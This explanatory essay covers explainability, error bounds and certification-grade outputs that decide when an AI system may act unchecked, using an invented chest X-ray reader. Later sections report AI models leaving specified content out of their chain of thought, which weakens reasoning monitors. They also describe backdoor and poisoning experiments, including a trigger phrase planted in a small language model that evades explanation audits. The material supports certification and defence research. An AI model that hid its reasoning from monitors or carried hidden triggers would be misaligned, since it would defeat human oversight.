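# Explanations and certification-grade outputs: what an AI decision must carry before it can trigger action on its own

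## What an explanation offers and what a decision to act requires

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced its answer. Many current models, especially neural networks, compute their answers through millions of numerical parameters that nobody can usefully read. Researchers have built tools that give a partial view of the computation, such as a coloured overlay on a medical scan or a ranked list of the factors behind a refused loan. Some systems also give reasons in prose.

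An organisation may want a system's answer to take effect before anyone has looked at it. A hospital might send out an X-ray report based on the model's reading alone, or a bank might block a payment. Whoever is accountable for that arrangement can ask why the system gave its answer, and whether the organisation may act on it without checking. Much of the evidence that would settle one of these questions leaves the other open, but standard-setters tend to treat them as one. For example, a draft specification on explainability from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes evaluating trustworthiness as the overarching goal of the field.

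### The terms

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, and even an error rate could meet it. Defining an explanation more narrowly, as an account of why the system produced the output, separates the question of what an explanation offers from the question of what a decision to act requires.

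Even in the narrow sense, "explanation" can mean two things, which ISO usefully separates. A rationale names causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not the system used it. A paragraph about clear lungs and a heart of ordinary size would be a good justification for the report "normal", even if the network had actually reacted to a marker that one ward's scanner prints in the corner of the film. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, since a system can give a right answer with a wrong account of how it got there.

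Three forms of explanation matter most for single outputs. One is the heat map, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the result. *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, uses a common method called Grad-CAM. It measures how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to features in the network's final convolutional layer, then overlays the result on the X-ray. Clinicians who reviewed 100 of these maps found that 93% focused wholly or partly on the lungs and chest, while 9% showed visible influence from image artefacts. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review doesn't show how the maps look when the classifier is wrong.

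A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the result. It suits tables better than images. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a clinician can judge whether body mass index and glucose are sensible grounds for a prediction, but a highlighted patch of pixels doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney that the clinician sees there. A written rationale explains the result in ordinary language. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that after-the-fact justifications, especially those that mimic human reasoning, can create a false sense of understanding.

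The question about acting calls for a trust decision: the choice to let an output trigger an action, send it to a person, or block it. The trust here is a matter of policy and not of feeling. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) separates warranted from unwarranted trust, and on that view more trust is no gain unless the system deserves it for the task at hand. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, put the requirement as a rule:

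take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf(D | E) is the confidence that evidence E is sufficient to warrant decision D, not the probability that the system is right. The organisation must fix the threshold τ(D) beforehand and set it higher where errors have worse consequences. Srivastava and Sah leave open how to measure Conf, so the rule gives only the form of a trust decision.

A certification-grade output supplies some of those contents. It is an output that carries four further items:

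- A confidence bound is an upper limit on an error rate, stated with the probability that the limit holds and the data and assumptions behind it.
- An applicability score measures how well the present input fits the operating domain, meaning the set of conditions for which someone tested and approved the system.
- The monitoring state is the current finding on whether the deployed system still performs as it did in testing: valid, in doubt or expired.
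- The permitted action follows from a graded-action rule, which ties the strength of the evidence to a step on a ladder: act, ask, defer, fall back or stop. Deferral means that the system declines the case and passes it to a person.

Developers typically set the thresholds and bounds with calibration data, labelled cases that they kept out of training.

"Certification-grade output" is a descriptive label that no standard appears to define. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) describes the certification of AI systems as not standardized. NASA's presentation *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* contrasts conventional software, which has an established route, with AI-enabled systems, for which it is unclear whether a route exists.

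The components of a certification-grade output predate the term. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) borrows the idea of an applicability domain from molecular modelling and proposes that a model send an alert when an input falls outside it. The closest method to the full combination is the uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a model without altering it. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper distinguishes uncertainty due to model fit, input quality and use outside the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) moves the method from cars to medicine. The wrapper returns an uncertainty estimate for each case, but someone still has to decide what action should follow from it.

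Explainability partly overlaps with the requirements for acting. Phillips and colleagues' principles of explainable AI include knowledge limits, which means that a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence. In their example, a bird classifier should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when shown a blurred bird. Both messages explain something, but their practical effect is to withhold an answer.

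### An invented X-ray reader

The following case is invented, but hospitals have reason to want something like it. The evidence review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the reported share of chest radiographs with pathology at between 1% and 20%, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal films. In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*), but the country's rules still require a human to sign each report.

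Suppose a hospital runs a network that may issue the report "normal" by itself but must send every other film to a radiologist. For one patient's film, the network outputs only the word "normal". A doctor who receives this output knows the network's conclusion but not how much to rely on it.

A heat map of the X-ray might colour both lungs but not the lettering at the edge. If the map is faithful, the doctor learns that the lungs influenced the result and the lettering did not, which is worth knowing. But the map doesn't show how often the network has been wrong or how this patient compares with those on whom the hospital tested it.

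Replace the heat map with a record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Output | Normal |
| Error evidence | No misses in 600 audited automatic reports; error bound about 0.5% at 95% confidence |
| Applicability score | 0.93, against a floor of 0.80 |
| Monitoring state | Valid; last audit nine days ago |
| Permitted action | Issue the report |

A "miss" is an automatic "normal" report on a film in which an auditing radiologist finds an abnormality. The bound on the miss rate is 0.5% because a system with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing 600 reports without a miss. Suppose the hospital's policy requires a bound below 1%, a score of at least 0.80 and an audit within the past 30 days. Changing one field at a time then gives the following results.

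| Field changed | New value | Permitted action | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | Act: issue the report | Lungs coloured |
| Error evidence | Two misses in 600; bound just over 1% | Fall back: radiologists read every film, and the network only orders the queue | Same |
| Applicability score | 0.74, because the file does not state the projection | Ask: the radiographer supplies the missing detail | Same |
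| Applicability score | 0.41, because the scanner is a model nobody tested | Defer: a radiologist reads this film | Same |
| Monitoring state | In doubt; last audit 45 days ago | Defer: a radiologist confirms each "normal" until the next audit | Same |
| Monitoring state | Expired, after an audit found a run of misses | Stop: the hospital withdraws the reader | Same |

The heat map stays the same because the software computes it from the pixels and the network's parameters, and these changes affect neither. Even a change in the applicability score leaves the heat map the same, because the score in this example draws on details in the file that the network never receives. Uncertainty wrappers similarly use information from outside the network. For a traffic-sign reader, *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* suggests checking the vehicle's GPS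 position against the area of intended use.

The 0.5% in the record is an upper limit on the average miss rate across the reports the system issues. The chance that the system missed a tumour on a particular patient's film could be much higher if the patient is unusual, and lower if the patient is typical. The miss rate also depends on how common abnormal films are, so a limit established at one hospital can't be assumed to hold at another. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which networks tuned for autonomous use caught more than 99% of abnormal films but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. Taking 99% and 50% as round numbers, about 0.02% of the automatic reports would be misses where one film in a hundred is abnormal, and about 0.5% would be misses for the same network where one in five is abnormal.

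The evidence needed depends on the action as well as the reading. Nash and colleagues mention a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. Evidence good enough to report that X-ray as normal would therefore not be good enough to close the patient's case. They also note that the profession has no agreed definition of a normal X-ray, and without one auditors have no firm standard for counting misses.

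### Approving a system and gating an output

The example involves two trust decisions, made by different parties at different times. Before the reader goes into service, a regulator or a hospital board decides whether to approve it. The evidence for that decision concerns the system as a whole, and developers often arrange it as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second decision, gating, comes later, and software makes it separately for each film.

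Srivastava and Sah focus on the approval stage. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and observe the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every time a clinician overrides it, and watches for drift, the gradual loss of performance as patients or equipment change. Hospital B let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy the model. They also say that evidence needs temporal validity, so Hospital A's case would weaken if it stopped renewing its evidence.

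*CoreSense* (2026) is a recent example of gating in robotics. The system retrieves records of earlier episodes that resemble the robot's present situation, and a gate then determines whether to proceed, re-observe, abstain or escalate. Resemblance only makes a record a candidate for evidence, and authorisation depends on the record's source, age and scope, any conflict with other records, and a minimum level of support.

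Neither decision can replace the other. An approved X-ray reader will eventually receive a film unlike any in its tests, and without approval, nobody has justified the thresholds the gate uses. The record connects the two decisions. Approval sets the 1% ceiling, the 0.80 floor, the 30-day limit and the ladder of actions. Each output takes its bound and monitoring state from the system, but its applicability score is specific to the film. Issued reports must also inform the approval, and this takes planning. Nash and colleagues observe that a department that removes radiologists from the process also loses its usual discrepancy audits, and they suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films the AI has classified as normal. The 600 audited reports in the example represent such a sample.

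### What explanations are good for

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York lists four reasons to explain a system's decisions: to justify them, to correct errors, to improve performance, and to discover what matters in the learning process. These uses are valuable, but the list does not include allowing a doctor to skip checking a decision.

Finding faults is probably the best-supported use of explanations. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) describes a credit model in which feature attributions, together with an analysis of the model's errors, exposed a pathology, so better understanding rightly lowered trust. The guidelines also describe trust without understanding, in financial firms that used neural networks to detect fraud years before reliable explanation techniques were widely available. Cinà and colleagues add that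 developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before the expense of a trial. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing systems and catching their biases.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview, finds that user studies support the idea that explanations help people reject misbehaving models, but that there is less support for the claim that they help establish trust in models that deserve it. The X-ray example suggests why. A heat map centred on the lettering at the edge of the film is a strong reason to stop, but a heat map centred on the lungs could be expected from many mediocre models as well as from a good one.

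Explanations also serve people who want to contest a decision. A woman whom a bank has refused a loan needs the grounds for the refusal or a counterfactual explanation, which Phillips and colleagues describe as the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. Knowing that the bank's model errs in fewer than 0.5% of cases doesn't help her. Phillips and colleagues also cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and European data protection law as reasons explanations may be necessary.

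People can also learn from explanations. Vinuesa and colleagues describe work on reducing drag in turbulent flow, where attributions identified the most important flow structures. Training a controller to suppress the mechanisms behind the drag worked better than training it to minimise drag directly.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations also belong in certification. Vinuesa and colleagues want to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", because a performance record has limited validity and gives little insight into how a system fails. *Diffused responsibility* summarises the philosopher Alex London's argument that empirical validation of reliability and accuracy should come before explainability. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation is no substitute for rigorous evaluation, but argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control.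 The practical obstacle to "trust by understanding" is showing that an explanation is correct. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) granted that a precise and correct explanation would help a certifying authority, but found that methods for showing correctness were still lacking. Five years later, Vinuesa and colleagues still list validation frameworks for explanations among the field's needs.

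### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these disputes includes mathematical proofs and tests on trained models. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, two models can match on accuracy, calibration and every other statistic of their tested predictions and still behave differently once conditions change. This is the most serious challenge to a record built from output statistics alone, but the proof does not establish how often such pairs occur in practice. Tests on trained models can begin to measure that frequency, though only for the networks and data that the researchers chose.

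Only experiments with people provide direct evidence of whether a heat map or an error figure changes what a doctor does. A deployed system shows that someone could build and run a gate, but without a comparison group its owner is in the same position as Hospital B. An incident report can establish that a system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. A lack of reports is weak reassurance because, as Nash and colleagues note, adverse events with medical devices are rarely reported. Regulatory texts are evidence of what a maker has to demonstrate before a system may act, but not of whether that demonstration predicts safe operation, which is an empirical question.

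## Proofs and model tests on what an explanation can establish

The doctor in the X-ray example could learn something from the heat map only if the map was faithful. Faithfulness is hard to establish, and for some of the most widely used methods there are proofs that a user cannot count on it. Shakhovska and colleagues, by contrast, give a proof against relying on output statistics alone. Both kinds of proof construct a pair of models that agree on everything the evaluator looks at but differ somewhere else.

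### One attribution, two models

People who consult a feature attribution usually want to know what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on the film affects the predicted probability of disease. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether attributions can answer such questions. They considered methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions φ for one input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a set of reference cases, the baseline:

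φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties, and many practitioners consider them more reliable for that reason.

Completeness alone is enough to cause trouble, as a small invented case shows. A lender's model has one input, the applicant's existing debt, and its output is a score out of 100. The baseline is a person with no debt. Two possible models run in straight lines between these values:

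| Existing debt | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 100 |
| 5,000 (the applicant) | 70 | 70 |
| 6,000 | 80 | 40 |

The applicant scores 70 and the baseline scores 20, so any complete method gives the debt an attribution of +50 under either model. But paying off 1,000 before reapplying would lower the score to 60 under model A and raise it to 100 under model B. An applicant who sees only the +50 can't tell which model the lender uses, and the natural reading, that debt helps, is wrong under model B at the applicant's current level of debt.

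The problem remains with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any applicant, any feature and a range around that feature's present value. They prove that for any choice of behavior within the range and any number, some model behaves that way and every complete and linear method assigns the feature exactly that number. The attribution depends partly on the model's outputs for distant baseline cases, so one can change the model far from the applicant until the attribution equals the chosen number.

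They then treat the user as someone running a test for a particular behaviour, such as "the score rises with debt". Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that it gives no alarm when the behaviour is absent. For any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who wants to catch the behaviour 90% of the time must therefore accept false alarms at least 90% of the time when it is absent, which is no better than random guessing. The result requires a baseline with some cases outside the range and a family of models rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attributions generally do identify how a linear model behaves.

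Both probabilities refer to the worst model in the family, so the theorem does not rule out attributions working on many of the models people train. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's local direction between a quarter and a half of the time for a very simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on which way to move a feature and on whether it mattered. Simpler local methods, such as taking the model's gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

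The image result needs careful interpretation because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature, and people do not read heat maps one pixel at a time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more encouraging about larger units, because it proves a positive theorem for attributions to groups of features. Its result for ordinary attributions is in one respect bleaker, since it proves that they fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also does not cover the Grad-CAM maps in the chest X-ray study, because Grad-CAM does not guarantee completeness, but this does not show that the maps are faithful.

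Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. A hospital worried about lettering at the edge of its films can erase the lettering, add it to other films and see whether the output changes. This advice seems right, and following it means relying more on tests and less on explanations as evidence.

### Written reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it seems more likely to have caused the answer than a rationale written afterwards. But it can explain the answer only if it includes the steps that determined the answer. Recent tests suggest that the most capable models rely less on writing those steps down.

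The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to solve mathematics problems without any written working, and measures each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model in the earlier tests had got beyond about six minutes. AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

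AISI cares about this because a typical safeguard is to have one AI system review another's actions and reasoning text, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, finds that many of the properties this safeguard depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Developers report the same of their own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also says that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

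These results undermine an inference that used to be reasonable, that if a problem is too hard to solve without written working, the working on the page must have contributed to the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, that inference now fails on mathematics problems of up to about 40 minutes' difficulty. Many decisions that a bank or clinic might want to automate are presumably easier than that, although difficulty in mathematics may not correspond closely to difficulty in other work. A tidy written rationale for such a decision is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached it. The results don't measure faithfulness directly, however, and a model that can solve a problem without written working might still record its real grounds whenever it does write.

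### Shen's case for testing behaviour

If explanations are this hard to verify, perhaps an organisation can do without them. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that it can. Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic function, a tool without motives, so that trusting it comes down to predicting what it will do. The user first draws up a contract, which specifies a distribution of inputs, one or more tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then a probability:

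P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

B stands for "behaviour certificates", Shen's term for evidence about how the model behaves, such as test results on unfamiliar data or proofs that link its architecture to its behaviour. Unlike Srivastava and Sah's Conf(D | E), Shen's measure is a probability that the system itself will perform as required.

Shen ranks the kinds of access a user might have to a model by level. At level two, the user can run the model on any input but cannot see inside it. Interpretability comes at level three. Shen claims that level-two access is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.

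The argument that explanations are unnecessary draws on familiar cases: aircraft collision systems operate without human intervention, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually stop checking their pulse after receiving a pacemaker. These examples are persuasive up to a point, but a doctor's ignorance of the electrocardiogram machine is harmless partly because its engineers understand it, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

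The argument that an explanation is not sufficient for trust is harder to reject. If trust is a prediction about a system's behaviour, explaining the mechanism matters only as far as it improves that prediction. Shen adds that an explanation can create another problem, because the user then has to decide whether to trust the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how serious that problem can get.

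Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce the amount of test data needed, produce more precise certificates and help where the contract is vague. The last use matters most for automatic action. A hospital with plenty of fresh films from the patients its reader will serve can estimate the miss rate directly. But if it doesn't know which patients and scanners will come, it has to infer the reader's future behaviour from indirect evidence, and statistics from the old films may not be enough.

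### The separation theorem

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that such statistics can indeed fail completely. The proof is short, and the X-ray reader can illustrate it.

1. Choose an input v that equals zero in every case used for certification. Here, let v be 1 if the film carries a stamp from a scanner that the hospital has not yet bought, and 0 otherwise.
2. Build two models. The reliable model f gives v no weight. The compromised model f′ is the same except for a weight W on v, so its score is s(x) + W·v where the reliable model's score is s(x).
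3. Test both. Since v is zero throughout, W·v is zero too, and the models return the same output for every film. They have the same accuracy and the same calibration, meaning the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. They also have the same conformal coverage, the share of cases in which a model's set of plausible answers includes the right one. Any other statistic that an evaluator computes from the same inputs, labels and outputs will agree as well.
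4. Compare how strongly each model's score responds to each input. These sensitivities differ by the size of W at the dormant input. Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as one minus the distance between a model's average sensitivity profile and a reference profile. The reliable model supplies the reference and scores 1. The compromised model can score as low as one likes, given a large enough W.
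5. Install the new scanner. For stamped films v becomes 1, the compromised model's score moves by W, and its predictions flip. The reliable model carries on as before.

A numerical check on a synthetic problem with 12 inputs supports this. Both models had an accuracy of 0.824, a coverage of 0.882 and a calibration error of 0.020. With W set to 8, the compromised model's fidelity fell to 0.19, and its accuracy after the shift was 0.409, compared with 0.824 for the reliable model. Shakhovska and colleagues also prove an approximate version for inputs that vary slightly during testing. In this version, the two models' statistics differ slightly, but the difference shrinks towards zero as the input varies less. In their simulation, the gap in coverage stayed below 0.005, while the gap in fidelity was about 0.4.

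A corollary is that a monitor that uses only certification data and outputs can't flag the compromised model more often than it falsely flags the reliable one. An error bound is such a monitor. The 600 audited reports in the X-ray record and the 0.5% bound would look identical for both models.

The mathematics is sound, but its practical implications are less clear. Fidelity here means resemblance to a model that somebody already trusts. If the compromised model had supplied the reference profile, it would have scored 1 and the reliable model would have looked suspect. The method can therefore detect a departure from a good model, but someone must first establish by other means that the model is good. The theorem also covers only numerical sensitivities, so it does not support certifying a system based on written rationales, which may bear little relation to those sensitivities.

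Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such faults requires access to its weights, gradients or activations. If a buyer can reach the model only through a vendor's interface, they say, certification has to move to a setting with that access, such as an audit on the vendor's premises. This seems too strong, because anyone who can run the compromised model on inputs they choose can set v to 1 and see the score jump. The theorem rules out detection from outputs on the certification data, whereas Shen's level-two access includes outputs on any data, so the two positions are compatible. The main obstacle is knowing what to try, since a tester can change 12 inputs one at a time but cannot try every phrase that might trigger a language model. Access to the internals may narrow that search considerably.

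An auditor with access can still miss the extra term. Suppose the term in the compromised model were W·max(0, v − ½), which takes effect only when v exceeds one half. The model's sensitivity to v would then be zero on every certification film, and an auditor who measured sensitivities on those films would find nothing. To detect the term, the auditor has to include cases in which v exceeds one half. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a set of reference cases that exercises every input.

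Another way to avoid the theorem is to add a detector that monitors inputs after deployment, which Shakhovska and colleagues accept falls outside its premise. In the X-ray record, the applicability score is this detector. It should catch a stamp that appears in no test film, provided the score takes account of that part of the film. A feature that was rare in testing but not absent would be harder to flag. The theorem therefore undermines an error bound alone more than it undermines the full record.

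### Does the explanation side add anything in practice?

Shakhovska and colleagues tested their approach mainly on 30,066 Telegram messages about war and 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. For the Telegram messages, a classifier predicts which ones people will forward most, and the Reddit task is similar. The main classifier is linear, so its attributions are exact. For each condition, the researchers measured coverage and explanation drift (S), which is the distance between the model's attribution profile and a reference profile. Coverage had to be at least 0.88 and S at most 0.20.

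Their main empirical claim is that the two measures fail under different stresses, so neither can replace the other. With 2,400 training messages, coverage on Telegram fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May, while S did not change. Cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised S from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage stayed above 0.90. The researchers found broadly the same pattern in five classes of model.

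The independence follows partly from the experiment's design. For a given amount of training data, S has the same value in every month because the researchers trained the model on January's messages and did not change its weights afterwards. The other half of the claim depends on choosing coverage as the prediction measure. January accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.72 as training data shrank, so an evaluator who looked at accuracy would have noticed the problem without using an explanation.

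Explanations did better under compression. When the researchers removed the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, S reached 0.26 while coverage was still 0.88, and coverage failed only under heavier pruning. This could be an early warning or a false alarm, depending on how well the pruned model would have performed afterwards.

The poisoning experiment matches the theorem most closely. An attacker plants a rare cue in training messages of one class, and the classifier learns to rely on it. As the share of planted messages rose from zero to 80%, the attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at about 0.90, and accuracy on validation data containing the cue rose from 0.73 to 0.89. S rose from 0.098 to 0.177, and Shakhovska and colleagues call it the only measured quantity that tracks the attack.

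Two things count against that description. S never reached the limit of 0.20, so the certificate would have approved the classifier at every attack strength tested. And although S correlates with the attacker's success at 0.79 over the five strengths, validation accuracy correlates with it at 0.80, calculated from the same published figures. The researchers' point is that a rise in accuracy looks reassuring, but an unexplained rise of 16 percentage points should also worry an attentive evaluator.

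The explanation audit failed on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to the Telegram task and planted a trigger phrase. Once a fifth of the messages in one class contained the phrase, the attack succeeded in 99% of cases, and coverage hardly changed. The audit also found nothing, because the auditors computed attributions on clean text, where the phrase never occurred. The researchers report this failure as a boundary case. Even without an attack, S for this model was at or above its limit for every amount of training data, so the certificate would have been of little use.

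They also built a monitor that works without labels, for use after deployment, before the right answers are known. They describe it as combining input drift, explanation stability and the model's uncertainty. The rank correlation between its readings and the true error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, but each figure comes from only five periods, which is very few. On Telegram the reading fell slightly between March and May while the error rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Each reading comes from the same period as the error it tracks, so the monitor can reveal a problem before the labels arrive but doesn't forecast one.

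The supplementary table identifies those readings as mean non-conformity alone, which is one minus the model's highest class probability. This is a statistic on outputs. Another of the published analyses compares the two kinds of evidence more directly, by measuring how much of the variation in true error each can account for:

| Collection | Prediction side alone | Explanation side alone | Both |
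|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 75% | 14% | 76% |
| Reddit | 57% | 25% | 67% |

Adding the explanation side made almost no difference on Telegram and a moderate one on Reddit.

Several of the most useful results depend little or not at all on explanations. When the classifier declined to answer the 30% of cases it was least fit to classify, its error rate on the remaining Telegram messages was 0.23, compared with 0.29 when it answered every case. For the Reddit posts, the rate was 0.27 instead of 0.32. The researchers also tested systems that combine several sources of data, giving less weight to any source whose inputs had drifted from their tested state. When the text source failed on Reddit, the error was 0.31 with this weighting, compared with 0.45 for simple averaging. However, the weighting raised the error slightly when every source was working, from 0.23 to 0.25, and didn't help when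 the text source failed on a Kyiv news channel.

A case study of 17 war-damaged bridges near Kyiv used the reliability of the satellite data to decide which verdicts needed an inspector. A simple threshold marked ten bridges as damaged, and two of those verdicts went to inspectors because the data from before the shelling were poor. An applicability score should account for both drifted inputs and poor data.

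### A certificate with six fields

Shakhovska and colleagues combine their proposals in a certificate that software would issue for a model and its explanation method under given operating conditions. The certificate centres on the "competence envelope", the conditions under which both the predictions and the explanations stay within their limits.

| Field | Content | Counterpart in the X-ray record |
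|---|---|---|
| Membership | Inside the envelope, at its boundary or outside | Applicability score |
| Coverage | Bound on the reliability of the predictions | Error evidence |
| Calibration | How well the competence signal matches actual errors | None |
| Fidelity | Lower bound on the faithfulness of the explanation | None |
| Stability | Upper bound on how much the explanation changes | None |
| Action | Predict, abstain, defer or fall back | Permitted action |

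The certificate is valid only if the coverage, fidelity and stability tests all pass. If any of them fails, the system must not predict. The issuer divides the permitted chance of error among the three tests to keep the overall confidence at the stated level.

This is the closest published design to a certification-grade output that also includes evidence about the model's workings. The calibration field is a good addition because the gate depends on the quality of the signal that operates it. The design has no field for the date of the last audit, although the software could recompute membership at any time. The two explanation fields would carry the same measurement, because fidelity in the experiments is one minus S.

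The certificate's main weakness is that every automatic action depends on an explanation test. Based on the published figures, that test would have passed a poisoned classifier and blocked a language model whether or not anyone had tampered with the model. An organisation adopting the certificate today would probably do better to treat the explanation fields as grounds for an investigation and use the other fields to decide whether the action goes ahead.

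### Explanations as items in an assurance case

Explanations are better suited to the assurance case that supports a system's approval, where an explanation can support one stated claim about the model, alongside other evidence, without having to justify any single output. For the X-ray reader, the claim might be that printed lettering does not influence the result. Attributions over many films can suggest which markings to test. The developer can then erase those markings or add them to other films and report how often the output changes. This approach follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first, and the behavioural test provides most of the evidence for the claim.

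Sensitivity profiles may be more useful when a vendor updates a model that a hospital has already approved. The approved version provides the trusted reference that the separation theorem requires. If the new version has similar accuracy but a very different profile, the hospital has a reason to test it again before letting it issue reports. A similar profile would be weaker evidence, because S changed little in the poisoning experiment. For closed models, the hospital would have to rely on the vendor or an outside auditor with the necessary access.

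Researchers who study the largest models have become more modest about what they can learn by examining the models' internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific practical problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar move. According to Lindsey, it used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, and it now gives priority to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. This includes monitors that read a model's internal activations and investigations into why a model misbehaved.

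Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of this kind because written reasoning may come to reveal less. Tools that still need improvement and evaluation are a weak basis for letting a system act unchecked. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, but a buyer or regulator with less access would find such tools harder to apply.

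## Statistical theory of error bounds for systems that may decline to act

The 0.5% bound in the X-ray record comes from a short calculation. Let p be the reader's true miss rate, and suppose that the audited reports are independent of one another. The chance of finding no misses in n reports is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes no errors in n reports, the 95% upper limit on its error rate p is the value at which the chance of seeing no errors equals 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is roughly 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 reports. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 error-free reports. At 99% confidence, the limit is roughly 4.6/n.

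The numerator rises to 4.7 after one miss and 6.3 after two. Two misses in 600 reports therefore put the X-ray reader's upper bound at 1.05%, above its 1% ceiling, although its observed miss rate was only 0.33%.

The 95% means that if many hospitals ran such audits, at most one in twenty would calculate a limit below its reader's true miss rate. It doesn't mean that this particular reader's miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.5%, since that chance also depends on what one believed before the audit. The calculation is valid only if the hospital fixes the number of reports in advance, rather than auditing until it finds 600 clean reports in a row. It also fails if the 600 films come from only 200 patients, or if the developer tuned the reader on them. A miss that the auditing radiologist also overlooks makes the limit too low.

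### Why the model's own confidence is not a bound

Most classifiers output scores that look like probabilities. A neural network's last layer typically produces softmax scores, positive numbers that add up to one across the possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that nothing guarantees these scores are accurate, and that overfitting can make them unreliable. A score of 0.99 for "normal" therefore may not mean a 1% chance of error. Learning how often films with that score are really normal requires checking the scores against calibration data.

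Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, conjectures that no system can prove that its confidence scores are calibrated without labelled data from outside the system. The conjecture has no formal proof yet, but it is plausible because the network would output the same scores whatever the correct labels were.

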